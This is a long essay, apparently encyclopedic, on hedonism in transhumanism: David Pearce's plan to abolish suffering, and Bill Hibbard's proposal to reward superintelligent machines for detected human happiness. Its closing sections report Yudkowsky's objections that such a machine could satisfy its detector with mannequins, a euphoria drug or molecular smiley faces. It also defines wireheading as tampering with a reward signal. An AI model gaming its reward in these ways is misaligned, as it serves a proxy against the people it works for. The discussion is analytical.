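# Hedonism in transhumanist and singularitarian thought, and the worry that it will shape the future after a technological singularity

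## Hedonism, the singularity and how the two came together

In philosophy, hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself. Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. The two came together in the mid-1990s, when the British philosopher David Pearce argued for using biotechnology to end suffering throughout the living world. A few years later, some writers on artificial intelligence proposed human happiness as the goal for machines far more intelligent than any person. Many of their colleagues disagreed, and some were alarmed. They expected a technological singularity, a point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast and deep for people to foresee. They feared that a person or machine with the wrong values at that point might make irreversible decisions.

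### Hedonism as a theory of value

The simplest version of hedonism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* is that all pleasure, and nothing else, is good in itself, apart from anything it causes or prevents, and that all pain, and nothing else, is bad in the same way. Friendship, knowledge and achievement therefore have value for a hedonist only so far as they are pleasant, bring pleasure or ward off pain. A dog bite is bad in itself because it hurts, but it may also spare the victim worse pain by teaching her to avoid dogs, and a hedonist counts both. The simple version also makes pleasure good even when it is pleasure in something worthless or cruel. Some hedonists accept this, while others develop more complicated versions to avoid it.

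Pleasure here covers more than bodily enjoyment. The encyclopedia lists relief, gratitude and tranquillity among the pleasures, and boredom, grief and dread among the displeasures, along with aches. Valence is a common technical term for how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. So a hedonist in this sense need not pursue food, drink or parties. She may find a quiet life more pleasant, or be too busy relieving other people's pain.

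Psychological hedonism is a different claim, that only pleasure or displeasure ever moves anyone to act. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, asserted both doctrines in the first two sentences of his best-known book, which is one reason people confuse them. The claim about motives has not held up well. Bishop Joseph Butler pointed out in 1729 that people want esteem and knowledge, and not only the enjoyment these bring. A soldier may choose a painful death to save his comrades. The psychological hedonist can always reply that the soldier wanted a brief feeling of heroism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that being able to tell such a story is no reason to think it true. These objections don't damage hedonism as a theory of value, because people could want many things for their own sake even if only pleasure were good in itself.

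Hedonism does not imply selfishness either. An egoistic hedonist counts only her own pleasure, while a universalist gives everyone's pleasure equal weight. The transhumanist hedonists are universalists who also count the pleasure of animals and of minds that nobody has built yet.

Philosophers usually discuss hedonism alongside two other theories of well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. According to desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or what she would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly. According to objective-list theories, certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These typically include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and most lists also include pleasure. Suppose a mathematician dies happy after forty years' work on a theorem, and her proof contains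 an error that nobody ever finds. A hedonist will say that her life went as well as it would have with a correct proof, because it felt the same. A desire theorist will say that it went worse, because she wanted to prove the theorem, not just to feel that she had. An objective-list theorist will also say that it went worse, but because she lacked an achievement, which would be a loss even if she had not cared about it.

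In ordinary life the three theories mostly recommend the same things, since people tend to enjoy what they want and to want what objective-list theories count as good. The theories recommend different things once someone can change feelings without changing anything else, which transhumanists hope will become possible.

Total hedonistic utilitarianism adds a rule for comparing whole outcomes: the best is the one with the greatest sum of pleasure minus suffering, whoever or whatever feels it. If vᵢ(t) is the valence of mind i at moment t, positive when the experience is pleasant and negative when it is unpleasant, then the value of an outcome is

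V = Σᵢ ∫ vᵢ(t) dt

The formula adds up each mind's experience over its lifetime, then adds those totals across all minds. It does not account for who the minds are or how evenly pleasure is distributed among them, and creating a happy mind raises the total just as making an existing mind happier does. One billion people with a lifetime balance of 50 units each make 50 billion. Ten billion simpler minds with 6 units each make 60 billion, so the theory ranks the second population higher. A hedonist can reject that ranking by caring about the average, fairness, or the people who already exist, so an objection to the sum is not necessarily an objection to hedonism. Negative utilitarianism instead gives reducing suffering priority over increasing pleasure, or leaves increasing pleasure out of the calculation altogether.

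### Transhumanism, superintelligence and the singularity

*The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) opens with an essay by the philosopher Max More, who wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism in 1990. More quotes the movement's FAQ on using applied reason to eliminate aging and greatly enhance human intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. Someone who changed enough in these ways would become posthuman, free of disease and inevitable death. Posthumans would also have more refined emotions, which More describes as "more joy, less anger, or whatever changes each individual prefers". He thus presents joy as one of several options from which individuals would choose.

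A superintelligence is a mind much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good gave the standard argument for expecting one. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design a still better machine. That machine could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The word singularity is slightly older in this use. It dates, according to More, to a conversation in 1958 in which the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann discussed an approaching point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later tied the word to greater-than-human intelligence and stressed that forecasting breaks down at that point. Writers still disagree about what would follow. In an interview with Aron Vallinder (2011) for a Swedish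 transhumanist magazine, Pearce contrasted the "digital nirvana" of the inventor Ray Kurzweil with the "dark forebodings" of the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the system that registers it, instead of on the things that usually cause it. This could involve placing an electrode in the reward centres of an animal's brain or, in a machine that learns from a reward signal, tampering with the signal. The idea is awkward for hedonism, because a theory on which only the feeling counts gives no immediate reason to object to the electrode. Pearce told Vallinder that wireheading could already abolish suffering, and that it appeals only to people with severe depression.

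### From the Extropians to effective altruism

Organised transhumanism began with the idea of "extropy" rather than with pleasure. The word was a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and More defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive for improvement. According to Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, More and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who was himself a leading figure in this history, thinks the institute's email list mattered more than its conferences because the list was where many people first encountered transhumanist ideas in the mid-nineties.

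The Extropians' creed was about growth. A version of their principles from August 1992, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, begins with "boundless expansion", which covers more intelligence, wisdom and personal power, an unlimited lifespan and no limits on self-realization. It does not list happiness among the things to expand. A later text of *The Extropian Principles* replaces "personal power" with "effectiveness" but still leaves happiness off that list. A reporter for the Ottawa Citizen (1995) found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians in the group celebrating "possibility, freedom and boundless growth". Max More has always insisted that improvement is a process with no final state of perfection. Under total hedonistic utilitarianism, by contrast, the goal is to find the arrangement that yields the most pleasure from the available resources, and any change after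 that is a loss.

Pearce came from outside this Californian circle. His online manifesto, *The hedonistic imperative* (Pearce, 1995), set out a biological programme to abolish all unpleasant experience. Bostrom, then a philosophy postgraduate in London, read it and sent him a list of sharp questions. The two met, and Bostrom suggested an umbrella organisation for transhumanists. In the interview with Vallinder, Pearce says he hesitated because he doubted that overcoming suffering was central to the transhumanist agenda, but Bostrom persuaded him.

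They founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. Bostrom says they wanted a home for transhumanists of every political colour and a more academically respectable movement, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. The association began with two documents, a short Transhumanist Declaration and a much longer FAQ on which more than fifty people commented. The Declaration, which the journal version of Bostrom's history reprints, commits transhumanists to the "well-being of all sentience", including machine minds, posthumans and animals as well as human beings. This is often cited as the hedonist strand in the movement's founding text, but the three theories disagree about what well-being is, so a desire theorist could accept this commitment as easily as Pearce could. The Declaration also asserts that people have a moral right to extend their own capacities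 if they wish, which is not a hedonist doctrine.

The singularity drew its own followers, whom Yudkowsky (2000) tried to define in *The Singularitarian Principles*. An earlier definition had included anyone who thought that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky defined a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end. His definition also requires that the singularity come about through technology rather than anything mystical, and that it be for everybody, which excludes a person who hopes to become the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind. The other principles describe what singularitarians tend to think, and he said that people could reject them and still be singularitarians.

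One of these descriptive principles concerns the prize, which Yudkowsky called Apotheosis and ranked above freedom from pain and above "a sterile round of endless physical pleasures". He hoped that every human being would grow endlessly in mind, intelligence and strength of personality, a hope clearly inherited from the Extropians. The passage is more useful as evidence of his loyalties than as an argument against hedonism. The argument is weak because hedonists do not confine pleasure to the physical kind, and a life of endless growth might well be the most pleasant one available.

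In two other passages, Yudkowsky dealt more directly with the fear that one party's values might settle the future. He thought it was a mistake to believe that the first group to develop the key technology would control the universe. The forces involved would be so much larger than people that ideological differences between individuals "wouldn't raise a blip". He called this a personal opinion and allowed that it might be wrong. He also wrote that he had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would be a super-ethical one. When he last revised the text, in 2001, he still thought this probable, but his work on "Friendly AI", the project of designing a benevolent machine, had made matters "a bit more complicated". Unless intelligence brings good values with it, designers have to decide in advance what goals the machine should have, or at least how it should find them, even though philosophers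 disagree about what is valuable.

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed building superintelligent machines that would value human happiness. A few years later, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered joy as one of several possible goals. Yudkowsky distrusted any fixed list of aims and instead wanted a machine that would work out its goals from what people would decide if they were better informed and better able to reflect.

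Utilitarian ideas reached the same circles by another route about a decade later. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good, took shape around Oxford between 2009 and 2011. Utilitarians were prominent in it from the start, among them Peter Singer, whose arguments about poverty and animals had inspired many of its members. The movement also had close personal links with transhumanism. Toby Ord, who co-founded the charity-pledge society Giving What We Can in 2009, had earlier written with Bostrom on why people resist human enhancement. According to an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Pearce is on the advisory board of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent suffering in the far future. Effective altruism has no official theory of value, and a utilitarian can add up satisfied desires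 instead of pleasures, so these links do not show that its members adopted hedonism. They did bring the habit of adding up value across individuals, including future minds.

### Why hedonism appealed, and to whom

Hedonism attracts technically minded people partly because it is simple. It recognises one good and one evil, and measures both on a single scale. An objective-list theorist has to say how much knowledge a friendship is worth, and a desire theorist has to say which desires count. The question about desires becomes acute once technology can rewrite them, since the easiest way to satisfy people may be to give them desires that are easy to satisfy. But simplicity is a limited argument for hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the defence that psychological hedonism is the most unified account of motivation, and replies that unity is one virtue of a theory among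 several. The same reply works just as well when simplicity is used to defend hedonism as a theory of value.

Pleasure also looks measurable, since people can report how they feel and scientists can compare the reports with brain activity. Whether this measures pleasure depends on what pleasure is, and hedonists disagree about that. Some think it is a distinctive feeling, which might have a signature that instruments could detect. Others think it is an attitude towards something, such as delight in the day, in which case scientists would also have to identify the object of the attitude. Critics have long objected that pleasures have no common measure. Psychological hedonists can set this objection aside, because people can pursue what they take to be the greatest pleasure even if the idea makes no strict sense. But total utilitarians have to answer it, because they must add up pleasure across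 different people and eventually across different kinds of mind, and nobody has yet found a unit for doing so.

Hedonism's wide scope is a stronger point in its favour. According to More, transhumanists typically judge a being's moral standing by its qualities, not its species, and most accept some form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and so could exist in a machine as well as in a brain. Anyone who believes both needs an account of the good that applies to pigs, people and computers alike. Friendship and achievement are hard to attribute to a pig, and harder still to an unfamiliar digital mind. Feeling good or bad is something they might all share, if machines can feel at all.

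Hedonism also suits engineers, because a person who holds that the good is a state of the nervous system can hope to improve the world by working on nervous systems. For someone who thinks the good includes true friendship or real discovery, that work is at most part of what is needed. Bentham could try to promote happiness only through laws and institutions. Pearce argued to Vallinder that the goal has not changed since Bentham, or since the Buddha, but that the means are now more effective: drugs, and later the editing of genes that affect mood and sensitivity to pain.

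Still, hedonists were a minority among the movement's best-known writers, and transhumanism has never had a single theory of value. According to More, transhumanists disagree far more about the basis of their ethics than about metaphysics or the theory of knowledge. Many, at least since the Extropians, have built their morality on virtue. Some prominent figures have more recently become utilitarians of various kinds, and he names Pearce as the most radical case. Several leading figures, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, rejected hedonism outright. Both think that a good future must contain more than pleasure. Pearce does not require his allies to share his philosophy. He told Vallinder that virtue theorists, pluralists and people who care about satisfied preferences can all endorse a radical enrichment of mood, and he asked only that it be an option.

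## David Pearce's plan to replace suffering with degrees of bliss

Pearce hopes biotechnology will bring about a world in which people and animals still have better and worse moments, but even the worst feel good. He calls the differences between these moments "gradients of bliss", and he thinks they could guide behaviour as pain and pleasure do now. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he expected this change to take about a thousand years and predicted that the world's last unpleasant experience could be dated precisely.

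### Moving the set-point

In *The Abolitionist Project*, Pearce (2007) explains that people are not happier already because each has a hedonic set-point, a level of mood around which they fluctuate for most of their lives. According to Pearce, twin studies show that this level is partly inherited. A promotion cheers someone up for a while and a divorce depresses them, but feedback in the brain then pulls their mood back. This return is usually called the hedonic treadmill. *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project* (reductholism) distinguishes it from the set-point, which matters because Pearce would keep the treadmill and make the set-point much higher.

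Pearce concludes that neither social reform nor wealth can make people lastingly happy. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* compares this with John Stuart Mill's realisation, while depressed in his early twenties, that achieving all his political aims would not make him happy. Pearce also claims that people paralysed in an accident are typically no unhappier six months later than they were before it. He doubts that people today are happier than hunter-gatherers were, though he admits that this is hard to prove. But he grants that long, uncontrollable stress can lower a person's happiness set-point. If circumstances can lower it, he needs more evidence than he gives that they can never raise it. His argument needs only the weaker claim that inherited temperament limits how much better circumstances can increase our happiness.

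Pearce considers electrodes in the brain, drugs and genes as ways round the limit. His favourite evidence for drugs in the manifesto is iproniazid, which doctors gave to tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s. After a few weeks many of the patients became exceptionally happy, although most had not been depressed, and they did not need increasing doses to stay that way. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down several of the brain's chemical messengers, and it led to the first antidepressants. Progress since then has disappointed Pearce. Thirty years after the manifesto, he told Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, that drugs were a stopgap. He said progress had been slow partly because the opioid system, which matters most for pleasure, is also the one most involved in addiction.

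Pearce now puts most of his hopes in genes. His models are people whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic. They are very cheerful by ordinary standards, though more so on some days than others, and they are not manic. Pearce describes them as energetic and productive, and says they respond appropriately to events. He would like prospective parents to choose or edit embryos so that their children have this temperament, and later generations to go well beyond it. He expects most parents to want happy children, if only because they are more fun to raise, but concedes that this is not a rigorous argument. The philosopher Mark Walker has defended a more modest proposal, called bio-happiness, for pills that would give anyone who wanted it the sunny temperament that a lucky minority inherit.

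### How a pleasant feeling could do the work of pain

Pain is useful because it makes people pull their hands out of fires and rest broken legs. Pearce argues that responding intelligently to the world depends on noticing differences in feeling, and that these differences can lie anywhere on the scale.

Suppose a mind's experiences range from −10 at worst to +10 at best, with 0 as neutral, and genetic engineers change the range to between +20 and +30. The simplest way to do this is to halve each old value and add 25.

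| Experience | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Burning a hand | −8 | +21 |
| A dull afternoon | 0 | +25 |
| Listening to Beethoven | +4 | +27 |
| Listening to Mozart | +6 | +28 |

She still ranks the experiences in the same order. She prefers Mozart to Beethoven, and she has a reason to avoid the stove because a burn is now the least pleasant thing on the list. Her attitude to risk is also unchanged. A coin toss between a burn and Mozart used to average −1, worse than a dull afternoon. It now averages 24.5, still worse than the dull afternoon, which is now 25.

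The shift does halve the gaps between her experiences, so her brain has to register finer differences to choose as well as before. The figures Pearce gave Raal avoid this difficulty, because he imagined a range from +70 to +100, which is wider than the present one and starts far above today's best moments. The shift also gives her much more to lose by dying. If her experiences used to average 0, an extra year of life was worth nothing to her in hedonist terms, but the same year now averages +25. She may therefore make different choices about how long to live, even though her choices between experiences stay the same.

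Pearce is also less attached to people's existing preferences than the Mozart example suggests. He offers to conserve them, but personally he would rather rewrite many. Evolution gave people a taste for status and domination because that taste helped their genes, and he quotes Genghis Khan on the happiness of seeing an enemy's cities in ashes. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012), he says that talk of keeping preferences may reassure conservatives, but that life after the change would most likely be too alien for humans to comprehend.

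### Why he rejects uniform bliss

A hedonist might well ask why the new range should have any dips. The woman in the example would feel better if she spent her whole life at +30, and under total hedonistic utilitarianism the dips would be losses.

Pearce's objections to undifferentiated bliss are mostly practical. Rats with electrodes in their reward circuits press the lever until they collapse from exhaustion. A person in the same state could not tell good news from bad. She would also not want to raise children, so natural selection would work against people like her, and if everyone joined her, humans would die out. In a passage that appears in Qualia Computing's *Low-Dose Ibogaine for Hedonic Tone Augmentation*, he adds that such bliss appeals to almost no one because people do not expect to survive the change. The resulting bliss would not seem to be theirs.

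None of this makes uniform bliss bad in itself, and *The Hedonistic Imperative* calls it a legitimate lifestyle choice. Pearce later admits that his case against it may be too quick, since our distant descendants could leave all the work to unfeeling machines and enjoy some state that nothing could improve. For now, he thinks it more prudent to aim for happiness and intelligence together.

### An offer to every school of ethics

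Pearce invites Kantians and Buddhists to support the plan, as well as the virtue theorists and pluralists he mentioned to Vallinder. He excludes only ethics committed to keeping involuntary suffering. For pluralists, who value art and friendship as well as pleasure, he quotes a line from *Much Ado About Nothing* about philosophers who cannot endure toothache patiently. Someone who has just shut her hand in a door does not want to hear about art or friendship. Her pain takes priority while it lasts, and Pearce argues that other people's pain deserves the same priority, because her point of view is not special. He also compares the abolition of suffering to anaesthesia, which surgeons adopted without waiting for moral philosophers to agree.

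The comparison works well for a depressed adult who asks for help, since almost any ethical theory would approve of treatment. It is weaker for the whole programme, under which parents would decide what their children are able to feel and scientists would decide for wild animals. A pluralist may also think that grief is the right response to a friend's death. Pearce would keep the functions of grief but remove the feeling, which might be what the pluralist wanted to keep.

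### Suffering first

Pearce is a negative utilitarian. Like a classical utilitarian, he regards pleasure and pain as a measure of value built into the world. He argues that nobody in agony has to work out whether the agony is bad. If it is bad by its nature when he feels it, then it is bad whoever feels it, because no one's perspective is privileged in science. A sceptic can reply that the agony is bad for the sufferer and that there is no further fact about whether it is bad. Pearce told Raal that a sceptic who could share the experience directly, through some reversible link between brains, would change her mind. She would certainly want the agony to stop, but it is less clear that this would settle the philosophical question. Pearce concedes that the hardest part of his case is explaining how a feeling can itself contain a moral judgment.

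Pearce disagrees with classical utilitarians about trading one person's suffering for other people's happiness. In a story by Ursula Le Guin, the delightful city of Omelas depends on the misery of one child locked in a basement. Suppose ten thousand citizens enjoy lives worth +50 each and the child's life is worth −1,000. The total is +499,000, so a classical utilitarian who has no better option should accept the arrangement. Pearce would refuse it no matter how many citizens there were or how happy they became. He also thinks classical utilitarianism implies that we should convert all available matter into pure bliss, a conclusion he does not welcome.

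Pearce's negative utilitarianism does not require the blissful half of his programme. Once suffering has gone, a negative utilitarian has no further duties, whereas a classical utilitarian must go on adding pleasure. A world where feelings ranged from 0 to +1 would satisfy a strict negative utilitarian as fully as one where they ranged from +70 to +100. Pearce wants superhappiness, but he has said since at least 2007 that it is less urgent than ending suffering, and he does not think that anyone has as pressing an obligation to bring it about.

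Pearce acknowledges weaknesses in negative utilitarianism. If agony is self-evidently bad, then pleasure would seem to be self-evidently good, which he calls a critical challenge. Strict negative utilitarianism also seems to require painlessly destroying a blissful civilisation to prevent a single pinprick. Pearce replies that the inhabitants' dread of destruction would be worse than the pinprick, so one should allow the pinprick. This reply fails if nobody warns them, and he admits that it needs more work. He told Raal that he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering, though in practice he wants the law to protect the sanctity of life.

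### The woman who smelled her burns

The plan depends on a few well-chosen genes reducing pain and distress in people who otherwise live normally. The most striking evidence that this is possible comes from one patient in Inverness. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a 66-year-old woman who needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that usually hurts a great deal. A year earlier, surgeons had replaced her hip, which had degenerated badly without causing her any pain. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also had long-standing memory lapses, such as losing a word mid-sentence.

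The explanation appears to lie in an enzyme called FAAH. It breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The woman had inherited a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active. She was also missing about 8,000 letters of DNA from a neighbouring gene, which the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than the blood of four other people, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son was missing the same DNA but didn't have the common variant, and he was only partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter weren't missing the DNA and felt pain normally.

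Later laboratory work has strengthened the genetic part of the explanation. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, cut the same stretch of DNA out of one of the two chromosome copies in human kidney cells, and FAAH gene activity fell by about half. They found two causes. The missing stretch contains a switch that boosts FAAH, and activity in FAAH-OUT normally stops the cell from attaching chemical tags that silence FAAH. The woman's own skin cells showed changes in a wider network of genes, which makes it harder to attribute her symptoms to any one of them.

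The evidence on the common variant comes from many more people. *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* describes a study of roughly 900 women having surgery for breast cancer. The 72 with two copies of the variant reported less sensitivity to cold pain than the others. This supports a link between FAAH and pain but does not show that these women were any happier.

Attempts to copy the effect with drugs have gone badly. Companies have spent two decades developing compounds that block FAAH, and Mikaeili and colleagues report that none has reached clinical use. One caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial, although researchers later traced the reaction to the drug's effects on other targets.

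The Inverness case is therefore good evidence that an unusual pair of variants can nearly abolish pain in someone who lives an active life into her late sixties. It is much weaker evidence about happiness. The researchers called her happy and optimistic, but nobody can tell from one person how much of her cheerfulness comes from these variants. Her score of zero on a depression questionnaire means she has no symptoms, but it does not measure how good her good days are. Above all, she often does not feel a burn at all, whereas Pearce wants people to feel it as a smaller pleasure that makes them pull away.

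### Objections from pain, depth and side effects

Her burns illustrate the most obvious objection, that people without pain will injure themselves. Pearce agrees that people would still need a warning of harm. He would make that warning pleasant or leave the task to artificial devices, since engineers can already program a robot to avoid acid without any agony. The robot example shows that avoiding damage does not always require suffering, but not that a dip from +28 to +21 would protect a human. Pain interrupts whatever a person is doing, and the plan depends on the dip interrupting a delightful conversation just as reliably, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

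Other critics worry that contented people would stop trying, but Pearce has better evidence against this objection. Raising the activity of dopamine, one of the brain's messengers for reward, tends to increase motivation and widen the range of things that seem worth doing, whereas long periods of low mood make people give up. Hyperthymic people are often very productive, which is strong evidence that people don't need misery to get things done. But they still feel pain and disappointment, so their productivity doesn't show how hard someone who felt neither would work.

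Some people say that happiness needs contrast. Pearce replies that nobody would tell a person in lifelong pain that she isn't really suffering because she has no happiness to compare it with. He adds that people who want contrast can have it between +70 and +100. Another objection is that a painless life would lack depth or meaning. Pearce answers that depression drains life of meaning and intense pleasure gives it meaning, so a happier world would also feel more meaningful. That is plausible as a claim about feelings, but many who raise the objection are asking whether a life has meaning, and a person can feel sure that hers does and be wrong.

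The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, whose reply follows Pearce's essay in the same volume, was more concerned with engineering. He recalled that roboticists in the 1980s tried to build intelligent machines in layers, and each new layer disturbed the ones below until the side effects overwhelmed the work. He expected the same to happen to people who edit their own genes. In an example from Pearce's essay, mice with extra copies of a gene called NR2B learned better but seem to have become more sensitive to pain. Pearce expects accidents, and answers that every ordinary conception is an unpoliced genetic experiment too. But natural selection has tested ordinary human genes in living people for a very long time, while the new combinations are untested.

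Nourbakhsh also predicted that permanent happiness would turn into drudgery, but this argument is weaker. If people experienced their lives as drudgery, the plan would have failed to raise their set-point.

### Rewriting wild nature

Pearce also wants to end the suffering of animals, including suffering that humans do not cause. He hopes that meat grown from cells will replace factory farming, which most people would agree is cruel. He also argues that a gazelle suffers no less because a lion, rather than a farmer, is responsible. Zoos do not feed terrified live rodents to snakes, and he asks why wildlife parks should permit the equivalent. In 2007 he proposed controlling animal numbers with long-acting contraceptives instead of predators and starvation, and then rewriting vertebrate genomes.

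By 2025 Pearce had a more specific tool in mind, the gene drive. An animal normally passes any one copy of a gene to about half its offspring, but a gene drive is engineered DNA that copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. Pearce told Raal that gene drives, together with tiny AI-guided robots, might one day manage the well-being and fertility of tens of thousands of species.

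Pearce answers the objection that nature is not ours to redesign by saying that people have a duty of care towards animals like the one they have towards toddlers. Against the objection that ecosystems are too complicated to run, he relies on the growth of computing power. He also argues that the project needs very little goodwill. Shoppers will pay a penny more for free-range eggs, though sales fall sharply at twenty pence more, so he expects people to help wild animals if technology makes the sacrifice trivial. This is a reason to think people might agree to the project, but not that it would be safe. Nourbakhsh's warning about side effects is more serious here than for a single person who edits her own genes, because a faulty gene drive could spread through a whole species before anyone understood what was wrong.

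### Pearce's view in 2025

Pearce used to think that moral disagreement was the main obstacle to his plan. He told Raal that he now blames status quo bias, the preference for things as they are. To illustrate it, he asks people to imagine meeting a civilisation that has lived in bliss for ages, and he doubts that more than a few would urge it to bring suffering back. The example exposes a bias in people who would keep suffering only because it already exists, but it does not address the risks of the transition, which the imaginary civilisation has already survived.

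Events since 1995 have left Pearce hopeful and frustrated. Biologists have decoded the human genome and learned to edit it cheaply. When the first gene-edited babies were born in China in 2018, he briefly thought everything he had foreseen was happening, but the authorities stopped the work. American companies now offer to screen embryos for intelligence, but he knows of none that screen them for mood. He believes one could already sketch a hundred-year plan to abolish suffering, but doubts society would carry it out.

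Unlike most singularitarians, Pearce does not believe that digital computers will ever be conscious. He thinks that an exchange of signals cannot explain how a brain with some 86 billion neurons produces one unified experience. More than 300 million Americans exchange signals all day without the United States becoming a single mind. He suspects that the unity depends on quantum states in the brain that digital computers, by their design, cannot use. He admits that this is controversial, since many scientists think the brain is too warm and noisy for such states to last long enough to matter. He also notes that the most intense experiences, such as agony and panic, are ancient, while logical thought hardly feels like anything. That is a fair reason not to infer feeling from intelligence, but it does not prove that an intelligent machine feels nothing. If he is wrong, he told Raal, the consequences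 for his project would be profound, because it would also have to cover the suffering of machines.

Pearce wants to use AI as a tool, for instance to model the effects of a genetic change before anyone tries it. But the superintelligence he hopes for would consist of our own descendants, with rewritten genes and computer chips in their brains. He argues in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that such beings would understand other minds so fully that they would feel another creature's pain as their own and act to stop it. By contrast, he thinks a digital superintelligence could fill the universe with bliss or misery, depending on its program, without understanding the difference.

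## Human happiness as the goal of a superintelligent machine

Bill Hibbard, the Wisconsin computer scientist, hoped to build machines that would work for human happiness, whereas Pearce hopes to make people happier by changing their biology. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected machines far more intelligent than people within about a hundred years. Unlike Pearce, he thought they would be conscious, and he imagined them holding conversations with billions of people at once. He doubted that anyone could ban them, because voters would not give up the prospect of wealth without work, so the remaining question was what the machines should try to do.

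### Hibbard's design of 2001

The best-known answer at the time was the Laws of Robotics, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov published in 1942. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being. Hibbard thought any such laws would be too ambiguous. Somebody has to interpret them, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring it reward. If designers chose the reward well, the machine would have no reason to look for loopholes.

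1. Fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Engineers build the result into a more intelligent machine as its permanent source of reward. The machine receives positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are unhappy.
3. The intelligent machine learns to predict how happy people will be in future, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and these predictions also count towards its reward.

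The third step is included because actions often have their main effects much later. A machine rewarded only for smiles in the next minute might hand out sweets all day. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002), Hibbard explained that a machine able to simulate the future could weigh immediate gratification against long-term happiness, as people do for themselves.

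Hibbard also warned against using average happiness as the reward. If three people score 8, 6 and −2, the average is 4, and the machine could raise it to 7 by killing the third. He wanted the machine to behave more like a mother, who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it. But he gave no formula for this in 2001, and a machine that learns from reward needs some way of combining many people's happiness.

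Hibbard's proposal departed from strict hedonism by counting only human happiness. He thought it too dangerous to give machines any goals in their own interest. He accepted that people would be responsible for the machines' happiness, and hoped that unselfish machines would be happy because the Dalai Lama teaches that love for others leads to happiness. A total hedonistic utilitarian would have to count the machine's pleasure equally with human pleasure, and in a mind that large it might outweigh everyone else's.

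### Dummies and drugs

In May 2003, on SL4, a mailing list for people interested in the singularity, Hibbard criticised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the institute's guidelines for safe AI ignored politics. He wanted governments to regulate what values machines could have. Yudkowsky challenged him to describe one regulation in enough detail to enforce it, according to the message Hibbard quoted in his reply.

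Yudkowsky wrote that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness could trigger its detector by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", or by giving people a drug he called euphoride. Either way, the design would seem to work while the machine was too weak to do anything but please people.

He put both objections in the same short passage, but they describe different problems. The mannequins feel nothing, so the detector is wrong to register happiness, and a perfect detector would not make that error. People on euphoride may feel wonderful, so even a perfect detector would register their pleasure, and the machine would keep supplying the drug. A hedonist therefore has to agree that the mannequins would be a disaster, but can call the drug a disaster only if it has other harmful effects, such as wearing off or leaving nobody to grow food, which a superintelligent machine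 could presumably prevent.

Hibbard (2003) argued in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that an intelligent mind's model of the world would connect happiness with family life, food, shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. A baby, he wrote, loves its mother at first for warmth, milk and smiles, and later learns to care about her much more richly. He added that he loved hearing happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

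Hibbard's comparison with his marriage does not help much, because he cared about his wife as well as the sound of her voice. Evolution and a lifetime among other people gave him that wider concern. The machine in his design has only the reward from its detector. A better model of the world would help it get more of that reward, but nothing in the design explains why it would start to care about anything else.

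### Can a superintelligence mistake a smiley for a smile?

Hibbard and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom was editing. In the chapter, Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 column and asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

The draft also used a story about army tanks, which Yudkowsky told at more length in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorts another 100 photographs without a mistake, but does no better than chance when the Pentagon tries it. The researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the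 story and acknowledged that it might not be true.

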